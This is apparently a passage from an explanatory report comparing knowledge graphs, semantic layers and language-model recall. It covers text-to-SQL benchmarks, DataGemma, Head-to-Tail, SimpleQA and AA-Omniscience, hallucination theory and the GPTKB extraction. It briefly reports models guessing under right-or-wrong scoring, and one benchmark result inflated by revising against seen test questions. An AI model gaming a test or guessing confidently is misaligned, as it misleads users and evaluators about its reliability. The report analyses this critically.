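The first rerun came from dbt Labs, whose software prepares business data for analysis. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) ran 11 of the benchmark's questions 20 times each. In 2023, GPT-4 had answered 32.7% of these correctly in SQL (higher than 16.7% because the set of questions is different). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both got 64.5%. Newer models have therefore closed much of the gap without any graph, but on raw tables they were still wrong about a third of the time.

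Ganz and Perigaud compared this with their company's semantic layer, which defines business measures and the links between tables. It serves much the same purpose as data.world's ontology and mapping, though it is not a graph of triples. The model picks a measure and a way to break it down, and ordinary software writes the SQL. At first the layer could express only 8 of the 11 questions. Both models got all 8 right and none of the other three, so each scored 72.7%.

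How the two methods fail may matter more than the 8 points between 72.7% and 64.5%. The user gets an error message when a question falls outside the semantic layer, whereas faulty SQL written by a model often runs and returns a plausible number.

### The graph or the description

A harder objection is that GPT-4 did better with the insurance graph because the graph came with information that the SQL prompt lacked. The database records agents and policyholders in one table, which marks an agent with the code "AG" and a policyholder with "PH". The SQL prompt named the column that holds these codes but did not list the codes. It also lacked the definition of the Agreement table, which links roles to policies. To find out who sold a policy, GPT-4 had to guess both the code and the join.

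In the graph condition, people had already put the join and the code into the mapping between the tables and the graph, so GPT-4 only had to use the relation "sold by agent". Nine of the ten list questions over many tables involve agents or policyholders, and GPT-4 got none of them right in SQL. The missing codes explain only some of the failures. GPT-4 also scored zero on the ten calculations over many tables, and only three of those mention an agent or a policyholder. In the others, it had the information it needed but failed on the long chains of joins.

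Sequeda and colleagues grant that one might call the result predictable, since the graph contains the context that a query needs, and reply that nobody had measured how much this context helped. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but they concede that context produced the gain, and a graph is only one way to supply it.

Later tests suggest that simpler methods work as well. Ganz and Perigaud had a language model add three tables to the insurance database, each joining several of the original ones. Accuracy in plain SQL rose from 64.5% to 90.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 84.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The semantic layer, which could now express all 11 questions, reached 98.2% and 100%. The model had designed the new tables to make those 11 questions answerable, so the scores are better evidence of accuracy on questions known in advance than on new ones.

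Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, did no modelling by hand. His company, Bodo, makes a query language called PyDough. A program first profiled every column, recording details such as its most common values, and a model turned each profile into a short description. A DeepSeek model then wrote PyDough queries using a stored map of the tables and their links. All 220 answers were right. Repetition may partly explain this result, because the system makes about 11 model calls per question and compares three candidate answers before choosing one.

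Even plain text can provide the context. *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*, from Cube, which sells a semantic layer, reports a test of three leading models on 100 questions about retail data. A description in a simple text file raised accuracy, and a stronger model without the description did not make up the difference. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes a model that wrote down the rules of a payments database as text and reached 100% on a public benchmark. That score is weak evidence, because the model kept revising its text after seeing which test questions it got wrong.

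How much a description helps also depends on the model. In the UniProt study, putting the curated ontology in the prompt raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, a small open model, from 15.7% to 44.4%, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.6% without it and 95.2% with it. Sonnet could learn the graph's structure by querying it, and apparently needed no further help.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than data.world's, which is that someone or something has to record what the tables mean and how they connect. A graph with an ontology does this, and it also runs the recorded joins the same way every time. So does a semantic layer, but with a text file the model has to write each join again.

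### When only the graph stores the fact

All the insurance tests kept the facts constant. In an experiment by the sales software company Rox, the graph sometimes held more information than the tables, so the two benefits can be distinguished. Lakshminarayanan, Lin and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of Agentic Retrieval*, put ten questions to models from eight families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The data were Rox's own customer records.

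For five of the questions, such as one asking for the closing date of a particular deal, the tables already contained the necessary links. Models were right 99% of the time in both conditions, and the graph used about 20% more tokens. The graph gave no benefit on these easy questions, where both conditions had the same facts and the eleven tables were well organized.

The other five questions needed a link that existed only in the graph, such as which customer an email belonged to. Models answered these correctly 8.9% of the time with SQL and 99.9% of the time with the graph. The tables stored email addresses without a customer number, so models tried to match on the address. One customer, Cloud Software Group, uses the domain cloud.com. A search for addresses ending in "cloud.com" also matched jumpcloud.com and icloud.com, so it returned 1,491 emails instead of 883. Telling the models in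 the prompt to match customers by domain did not help, and neither did more reasoning. When GPT-5.5's effort setting was raised from lowest to highest, it used eleven times as many tokens, but its accuracy stayed flat.

The experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tests the value of stored facts, although they credit the graph. Before the test, a program had worked out which domains belong to which customer and saved the answer as links. A two-column table of emails and customers could have held the same answer, but the experiment did not test one. The researchers also chose questions that needed exactly the three kinds of link they had added. The test does establish that strong models, given plenty of time, could not reconstruct this information when a question arrived. Someone has to work it out beforehand, and the answers can only be as accurate as that work.

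### DataGemma puts two figures side by side

A model may misremember a public statistic, and finding the right figure in a large database takes an exact query. Data Commons, an open project by Google, combines statistics from the United Nations, national census offices, health agencies and other bodies into one graph. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowing When to Ask* that it holds more than 250 billion data points and 2.5 trillion triples. It has over 180,000 kinds of statistic for the United States, far fewer for other OECD countries and fewer still for the rest of the world.

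Google trained the DataGemma models to consult Data Commons, and its researchers tested two designs. In the first, called retrieval interleaved generation, the model answers a question such as whether the world is using more renewable energy as usual, but writes a short question next to each statistic.

1. The model drafts a sentence that gives the share of renewables in world energy use from its weights. Beside the number it writes a plain-language question describing it, with the statistic, the place and the date.
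2. A separate program splits this question into parts. It finds the statistic by searching for similar meanings, the place by matching names, and any comparison or ranking by fixed patterns.
3. The program fits the parts into a template, such as "How many XX in YY", and sends a structured query to Data Commons.
4. The reader sees the model's figure, the graph's figure and the source of the latter. In the researchers' example, the graph's figure is 18.71% for 2021, from the United Nations' database on its development goals.

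The model writes its question in ordinary words, so it doesn't have to supply identifiers, which it might make up. It learned the format from about 400 examples, which a larger model annotated and people corrected.

The researchers wrote 101 test queries, and people who knew Data Commons and official statistics sites judged each figure. The table covers only cases where Data Commons returned a figure. The two versions of the model have 7 billion and 27 billion weights.

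| | 7B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of figures judged | 366 | 114 |
| Graph's figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Only the graph was right in 55.5% of the smaller model's pairs, and only the model was right in 2.7%. For the larger model, the shares were 49.1% and 7.0%. A reader who always chose the graph's figure would seldom have passed over a correct figure from the model, but would still have been wrong about four times in ten.

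Most of those errors can be explained without bad statistics. In 21–27% of the pairs, the search program returned a figure that was related to the question but did not answer it, often because Data Commons had no data for the exact match. In another 7%, the model's question did not properly describe the model's own statistic. In such cases, the reader may get a correct official number for something slightly different from what the sentence claims, and the citation to a respectable source could make the mistake more convincing.

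More often, the graph had no figure at all. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that Data Commons answered only 23–24% of the models' questions, but their counts suggest a higher share, with 366 figures from 793 questions (46%) for the smaller model and 114 from 407 (28%) for the larger. Either way, more than half the questions went unanswered, mainly because Data Commons lacked the data. This was the case for 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger one's.

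The models are also small and date from 2024. Today's best models answer hard factual questions far more accurately, so their own figures would probably be right much more often than 5–17% of the time. That would narrow the gap, but they would still need a source for statistics that agencies publish after their training ends.

### Tables in the prompt

The second DataGemma design retrieves data before writing the answer. A small tuned model turns the user's query into several questions for Data Commons, which returns whole tables. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, then writes the answer with the tables in its prompt. The prompts averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, because a table comparing all countries over many years has many rows.

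About 99% of the numbers in Gemini's answers matched the tables, but only 72–76% of the conclusions it drew from them were correct. Some of the rest were false, such as a list of top countries that left one out, and others had no support in the data. For example, a model inferred a large population of young professionals and families from a median age of 35.

Coverage was again the weak point, as only 24–29% of the 101 queries received an answer with statistics from Data Commons. Without the tables, Gemini gave statistics in 9% of its answers, and 39% of the 28 figures it gave were right. The tables led Gemini to give statistics more often and more accurately. The 99% figure measures only whether the answer agrees with the table, so it does not account for tables that are wrong or irrelevant to the query.

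### Graph retrieval and text retrieval

The usual alternative to putting tables or triples in a prompt is to retrieve passages of text. A text search for Turing Award winners from Latin America may miss a page that mentions only Caracas, which the graph links to Latin America. Text should work better for explanations and for facts that nobody has entered as triples.

Many writers on graph retrieval have in mind a graph that nobody curated. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, a program builds a graph from a set of documents, divides it into clusters of related entities and summarises each cluster. In *LLMs+Graphs*, Khan, Sun and Huang (2026) credit this kind of retrieval with better accuracy than retrieval from flat text, but they give no measurements of their own. Any such gain comes from organising the documents, because a text search would find the same facts. Extracting the graph can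 also introduce errors that are not in the documents.

Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, likewise report gains for graph retrieval from earlier work, but they emphasise that it, like text retrieval, returns only what its source holds. Asked about common uses of a microwave oven, a model that keeps to an incomplete graph may say only that microwaves reheat food, while an unaided model may list more uses but include a false one, such as charging electronic devices. They argue that evaluations often hide this problem by using questions the graph is known to be able to answer. DataGemma's 24–29% shows how large the problem can be when people write questions without that restriction.

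Neither method protects a reader from a wrong fact in the source, which a model may copy into its answer as faithfully as a correct one. Dolci and colleagues propose checking each claim against several graphs after the model has written it, and marking claims that no graph can confirm or refute as unverifiable. They have not yet built or tested the full system.

A fair comparison of the two methods would put the same facts into both forms and ask the same model the same questions, but neither experiment in this section does that. The insurance benchmark compares SQL with SPARQL, and DataGemma's tests compare Data Commons with a model with no source to consult. A model with a search engine might have found many of the same census figures in the agencies' own reports, along with some that Data Commons lacked.

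## Head-to-Tail, a test of whether model weights can replace a graph

The graph did better in the DataGemma tests because the models' own figures were often wrong. A model that reliably recalled what it had learned would need no graph for those facts, and researchers have been measuring for years how close models come to reliable recall. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned 34,039 Wikidata facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". They had several models rank about 21,000 single words to fill each gap. BERT-large, the best model, ranked Rome first for Conti's birthplace and the correct answer, Florence, a close second.

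BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The researchers also ran a standard extraction program over Wikipedia sentences that stated the same facts, with generous help in matching names to entities, and it scored 33.8%. They concluded that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to databases extracted from text. This is a modest claim, because they compared BERT with a database built by a program and used Wikidata, the curated graph, only as the source of correct answers.

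### Questions drawn from graphs

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in the subtitle of *Head-to-Tail*, "Will LLMs Replace Knowledge Graphs?" The researchers, who worked at Meta, generated 18,171 questions from existing databases. Half came from DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia, and the rest from the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two catalogues of academic papers.

Each question asks for one part of a triple. For example, DBpedia records that the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, is Churchill College, Cambridge, and a template turns this into "What college is the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford?" GPT-4 answered Balliol, which is another Oxford college. Sun and colleagues left out properties whose values change. In the film, book and academic data, they also left out recent entities that might not have been in the models' training data.

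They split the entities by popularity in three steps.

1. They ranked the entities by views or votes where a database had them, and otherwise by a count such as the number of facts about each entity.
2. They went down the ranking and kept a running total of popularity.
3. They called the entities that made up the first third of the total the head, those in the second third the torso, and all the others the tail.

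The groups differ greatly in size. On IMDb, the head is the 767 titles that account for the first third of the votes, the torso is the 4,113 titles that account for the second, and the tail is the more than 7.5 million titles that share the last. The test has equal numbers of questions about each group.

The prompt told each model to answer briefly and to reply "unsure" if it was not confident. ChatGPT marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human judgement on 98% of 840 sampled answers. Each answer counted as correct, hallucinated (wrong or partly wrong) or missing ("unsure" or blank).

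### Fewer correct answers towards the tail

The newest of the 16 models tested, GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023. Current models recall far more, so the percentages below reflect only what models could recall at that time.

| Group | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 hallucinated | GPT-4 missing | Llama 2 correct | Llama 2 hallucinated | Llama 2 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
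| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers towards the tail. GPT-4 replied "unsure" much more often there, so it also gave fewer wrong answers. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on head entities and 54% on tail entities. Llama 2 replied "unsure" hardly more often for obscure entities than for famous ones, and it gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones.

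Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 answered only 46.0% correctly. In some of its errors, it seems to have confused an obscure thing with a famous one. For example, when asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

GPT-4 answered 41.7% of the film questions correctly, which is the average of 59.3% for the head, 55.0% for the torso and 10.9% for the tail. But more than 98% of the people and titles on IMDb are in the tail. If the tail score holds for all of them, GPT-4 could answer such questions for only 11 or 12% of the database's entries. Someone who wants to replace IMDb would get that lower figure, though a user who asks about well-known films would see accuracy closer to 41.7%.

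A small change to the prompt can also affect how often a model attempts an answer. The standard prompt contained one example question with its answer. When the researchers replaced it with an example of the same type as the question being asked, ChatGPT's correct answers on tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its hallucinations rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. The new example apparently led ChatGPT to answer more questions, and most of the extra answers about these obscure entities were wrong.

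*Head-to-Tail* cannot show that graphs are more accurate than models, because its questions and answers both came from the databases. Looking up the answers in those databases would score 100% even where an entry is wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that graphs hold little about obscure entities. They propose keeping popular facts both in a model's weights and in a graph, and storing obscure or recent facts as triples that a model can fetch.

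Later evidence contradicts the suggestion in *Head-to-Tail* that size alone does not bring knowledge. The paper based this on a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, which did no better than one with 33 billion (17.8% against 18.2%). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a much broader comparison of 93 models from 19 companies, finds that the number of weights accounts for about 91% of the variation in factual recall. Its explanation is that facts, unlike reasoning skills, do not compress, so a model needs room for each one.

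### Recall without search since 2024

OpenAI's SimpleQA became the standard test of unaided recall. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected questions with a single indisputable answer and chose them to be hard for GPT-4. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the questions asked when various Colombian towns were founded) and questions on which sources disagreed. Among similar questions, they favoured those that three leading models had all got wrong, so models score lower on SimpleQA Verified than they would on ordinary questions.

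The first version of AA-Omniscience, the harder test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, ranges from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The table shows the models' right and wrong answers separately. For AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. The Gemini 3 figures come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and the Claude Fable 5.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' September 2026 *AA-Omniscience* results.

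| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
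| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same version of the same test are comparable. In AA-Omniscience's first version, the share of right answers rose by 13 percentage points between the two models, and the share of wrong answers fell by 17. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the result in the last row is more impressive than it looks.

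Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions that it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. On version 1.1, two settings of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. Neither was among the top three on net score, which implies that they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly and declined most of the others. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gives more right answers than Gemini 4 but also far more wrong ones. A system that can look up whatever the model declines may do better with a model like Gemini 4.

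A low hallucination rate is not by itself evidence of knowledge. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, which must have declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models decline when they lack an answer, using 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are drawn from wiki pages written after a cut-off date. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at declining these questions. Without retrieval, reasoning before answering made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to decline them and none more likely.

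### Why rare facts fail

A model may fail to produce an obscure fact because it never stored the fact or because it cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on facts from Wikipedia and found that it had stored 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read pages.

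Recall also depends on the direction of the question. If a model has read that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, asking where Oasis first played follows the order of the text, while asking which band played its first gig there reverses it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the models chose from four options, so the connection was in the weights. Ordinary rewording made no significant difference in these tests.

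Reasoning before answering recovers 40–65% of the facts that the stronger models had stored but could not state directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap between popular and obscure facts from 21 points to about 12. Reasoning therefore helps a model find facts it has stored, but the *DeclineCraft* result shows that it can also make a model more willing to answer when it has not stored the answer.

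The subjects of Wikipedia's least-read pages are still far better documented than most of the world. The tail in *Head-to-Tail* includes millions of film workers and academic papers, and many of them may appear once or never in a model's training data. Better recall cannot help with these. The model also cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts, the way it can work out the spelling of an unfamiliar word, because nothing else about a person determines their birthday.

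### A floor under the error rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, use birthdays as an example to argue that training on text makes some errors unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

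They start with an easier task than writing true statements, which is telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements half and half with random false ones. A language model can sort them if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

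For people who never occur in the training data, a model can sort correct from incorrect birthdays no better than chance, so it gets half of them wrong. By the formula, its error rate when it writes such birthdays is close to 100%. This makes sense, because a random date is right one time in 365.

The next step is to estimate how often a model will face such a question. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these concern people whose birthday is stated only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. So the next statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and Alan Turing devised this way of estimating it.

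A base model, meaning one that has only learned to imitate text, will give a date for those new people because the texts it imitates give dates. Almost all of these dates will be wrong. The share of facts that occur once in training is therefore roughly a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that occur once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, as when a forecaster expects rain on 30% of days and it rains on 30% of days. In the example, s is 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points (E is 364) and the third subtracts about 1.5. With δ at zero, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable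 training method can keep the error rate to about 20.1%, so this minimum is close to the lowest achievable rate. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%.

The facts that occur once are used only to estimate the error rate. The model may well have memorised them, and its errors come mostly from people who don't appear in its training data. The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people as often as texts mention them. Someone who asks only about celebrities will see far fewer errors, and a genealogist will see more.

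### Why training afterwards does not remove the guessing

The further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame much of the failure to do so on how people test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know". Under the usual scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would average ten points by guessing and get none by admitting ignorance. Training models to do well on such tests therefore also trains them to guess.

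For example, on SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 answered 59.5% of the questions wrong and Claude Opus 4 answered 16.3% wrong. GPT-4.1 still ranks higher on accuracy and on the benchmark's main score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give Claude Opus 4 a score of 2.9 and GPT-4.1 a score of −19.7.

Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would lose it one point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1). AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so a model that is 60% sure still gains on average by answering.

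Test makers have partly adopted this kind of scoring. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the main ranking of models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The best net score on its first version rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Models both knew more and guessed less in that period, so it is hard to tell how much the scoring contributed. Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment to measure how changing the scoring affects guessing, so their explanation remains plausible but unproven.

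### What the limit does not cover

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", rejecting the claim in some headlines about such proofs that language models will always make things up. The proof assumes a calibrated model, and a developer can give up calibration by training the model to decline to answer more often than its training texts do. They give the example of a system that would never hallucinate because it answers from a fixed table of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". A curated graph works much like that table, since a query for a missing birthday returns nothing, whereas a base model returns a date.

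The limit also assumes that facts follow no pattern. But a model can often guess someone's native language from their birthplace, so it may do better on such facts than the formula allows. Other assumptions favor the model. Real training data contain false statements, which a model can learn, and the proof does not account for facts that a model has stored but cannot recall. Actual base models could therefore have error rates well above the limit.

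The biggest omission is search. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models could use tools, so a few web searches remove most of the errors that the proof concerns, at least for questions whose answers are on the web. Programs like GPTKB, which extract a whole database from a model's weights, work without search. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong scoring a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. Search also adds a problem, since the model may find a page that contradicts what it has stored.

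## GPTKB, a database extracted from a language model

Tests such as *Head-to-Tail* measure a model's recall on questions that researchers choose in advance. GPTKB, a project at TU Dresden, instead uses a program that asks a model for every fact it can state about one thing. The program then does the same for each thing named in the answer, and so on, and saves the answers as triples. Anyone can query the resulting database in SPARQL, as they would query Wikidata.

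### From Vannevar Bush to 101 million triples

For the first version, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The extraction has five steps.

1. The researchers choose a starting point, or seed. They picked Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who in 1945 described a way of organising knowledge by links.
2. The program asks the model for all the facts it can give about the seed, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It tells the model to return an empty list for a subject it doesn't know.
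3. The model sorts the objects of these triples into named things, such as MIT and Bush's birthplace of Everett, Massachusetts, and other values, such as dates. Before the researchers had a good filter for this step, the extraction wandered off into translations and facts about words.
4. Each new name becomes a subject, and the program returns to step 2. It reaches MIT after one round, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three.
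5. After ten rounds, the program stops and merges duplicates. It compares names as vectors and folds rare relation names into similar but more common ones, for example "isA" into "instanceOf". It also merges two people if they have the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common.

The program asked about 5.8 million names, and the model returned facts about 2.9 million of them. The run took 27 hours and produced 101 million triples. Fees, including those for trial runs, came to 3,500 dollars, or about one dollar per 29,000 triples. At Paulheim's rate, entering a single triple by hand costs more than a dollar.

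### What the first check found

To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 triples at random. For each triple, a program searched the web for the subject and object and collected excerpts from the top five results. Another model, Llama 3.1, then judged whether the excerpts supported the triple. It classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false.

A plausible triple is consistent with the excerpts but is not stated in them. The 31% therefore depends on how much a few excerpts can contain, and the share of true triples could be almost anywhere between 31% and 92%.

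The same kind of check on the entities found web evidence for 74% of them and none for 17%. Fictional characters did worse than real people, partly because the model made up characters by continuing numbered series, as with Agent 71 and Agent 72. Mostly correct entries can also contain made-up facts, such as the wife the model invented for the cartoonist Jorge Cham.

GPTKB also usually records marriages from only one side, a gap that sampling single triples would not find. A consistent store would record each marriage under both spouses, as Wikidata does. Only 8,000 (2.5%) of GPTKB's 318,000 spouse triples have a matching triple in the other direction. Similarly, only 6,000 of its 61,000 triples naming a parent company have a matching triple that names the subsidiary.

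Hu and colleagues connect this with models' difficulty in reversing facts, which Calderon and colleagues later measured in much stronger models. Other causes probably contribute. The model may use a woman's maiden name in one place and her married name in another, or return an empty list for the little-known spouse of a famous person.

A missing reverse triple is an omission rather than a false statement. Software could fill most of these gaps with the rule that if A is married to B, then B is married to A. The rule would also copy errors, for example by listing Cham as the husband of his invented wife.

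### Two Munichs

The first version used names as identifiers, which caused two errors. Different things with the same name shared one entry, so facts about the city of Munich could mix with facts about *Munich*, Steven Spielberg's 2005 film. Things with several names had several entries. The river Elbe had five, some giving its length as 1,094 km and others as 1,091 km.

Version 2.0, from August 2026, addresses both errors during extraction. It gives each entity an identifier, a label, a short description and a list of other names, much as Wikidata does (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*). GPT-5.1 generates the facts and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini identifies which names refer to the same thing.

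Suppose the store already contains E21335, labelled "Munich" and described as the capital of Bavaria. GPT-5.1 then generates the statement that *Munich* is a notable work of the French actor Mathieu Amalric.

1. The program looks up the five existing entities whose names are most similar to "Munich". It shows them to GPT-5-mini with their descriptions and the new triple.
2. GPT-5-mini can pick one of the five, "none of the above" or "unsure". A city is not an actor's notable work, so it should pick "none of the above".
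3. GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity, using the triple as a clue. It describes *Munich* as a 2005 historical drama thriller.
4. The program compares this description with those of existing entities named exactly "Munich". None of them is a film, so it creates a new entity, E854833.
5. Later, when the program asks GPT-5.1 for facts about E854833, it includes the description in the prompt. The model can then list a director and cast instead of a mayor and a population.

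If the triple had been about a major city in Europe, GPT-5-mini should have matched it to E21335 in step 2. If the name had been "München", the program would have saved that as another name for the city.

Step 4 matters most for names that many entities share. The finished store has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", for many different universities, so a list of five candidates will often omit the right one. Hu and colleagues also built a small store without step 4 and checked 100 mentions that the program had matched to existing entities. In 22 cases the store contained a duplicate of the entity.

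The method is slow because the program cannot safely process everything at once. If it processes two mentions of Munich at the same time before the store contains the city, it finds no existing entry for either and creates the city twice. It therefore holds back most mentions of a new name until it has processed the first. The full run took 70 days.

Version 2.0 of GPTKB reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. A store that identifies entities only by name lists 365 members of the eurozone, while version 2.0 lists 30. The eurozone has 21 member countries.

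Merging still introduces some errors. Hu and colleagues checked 100 matches between a mention and an entity with a different name, and 9 were wrong. Of 100 matches between identical names, 2 were wrong. In one of these two, GPT-5.1 had produced a plausible triple listing an Italian duke's mother, Eleonora Gonzaga, as an influence on him. The pipeline made the triple false by linking it to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later.

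### Comparing the versions

Version 1.5 came between the two. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built it with GPT-4.1 and the older method, and describe it in *GPTKB v1.5*. The table lists all three versions.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that stated the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
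| Cost in fees | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True, judged by a model | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible, judged by a model | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| False, judged by a model | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| True, judged by people | – | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |
| False, judged by people | – | 14% of 100 | 2% of 200 |
| Entities also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |
| Fees per 1,000 true triples | 11 cents | 19 cents | 20 cents |

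The 31% and 94.5% in the rows on truth are less than two years apart, but they are not directly comparable because several things changed at once, including how truth was measured.

Much of the rise comes from the stronger model. In their first study, Hu and colleagues ran the same check on samples covering about 20,000 entities from each of three models. The check confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 and 78% from GPT-4o.

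The check also changed in version 2.0. The judging model now writes its own search queries, whereas earlier checks used a fixed query for every triple. Hu and colleagues compared three judging models, which marked between 76% and 84% of triples as true but classified the rest differently. Llama 4 Scout, with fixed queries, marked 19.9% of all triples as false and none as plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their own queries, marked only 1.7% and 1.4% as false and most of the remainder as plausible.

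Llama 4 Scout's breakdown looks very similar to the one for version 1.5, which also came from a fixed search routine. So much of the fall in false triples from 19.5% to 0.5% may be due to the judge. Some of the fall is probably real, since people also found fewer false triples in version 2.0.

Another new element is the description of each triple's subject, which the judging model saw alongside the triple. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the project's website, reports that without the description, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

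The descriptions may be meant to help judges identify the subject of a triple. A judge who sees only that Munich was directed by Steven Spielberg may think of the city rather than the film and call the triple false. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, so a judge who relies on them accepts part of the model's account before checking the rest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Which figure matters depends on how someone uses the store. A person who reads an entity's page sees the description and can tell which Munich it is about. A developer who loads only names and relations into another system loses that description, just as one who loads Wikidata's truthy data loses the dates, so the 80% figure is closer for that use.

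Finally, version 2.0 is smaller. The extraction starts with famous things and moves to obscure ones, so a run that stops early contains fewer of the facts that models get wrong. In version 1, the check confirmed 38% of triples from the first five rounds and 31% of those from all ten.

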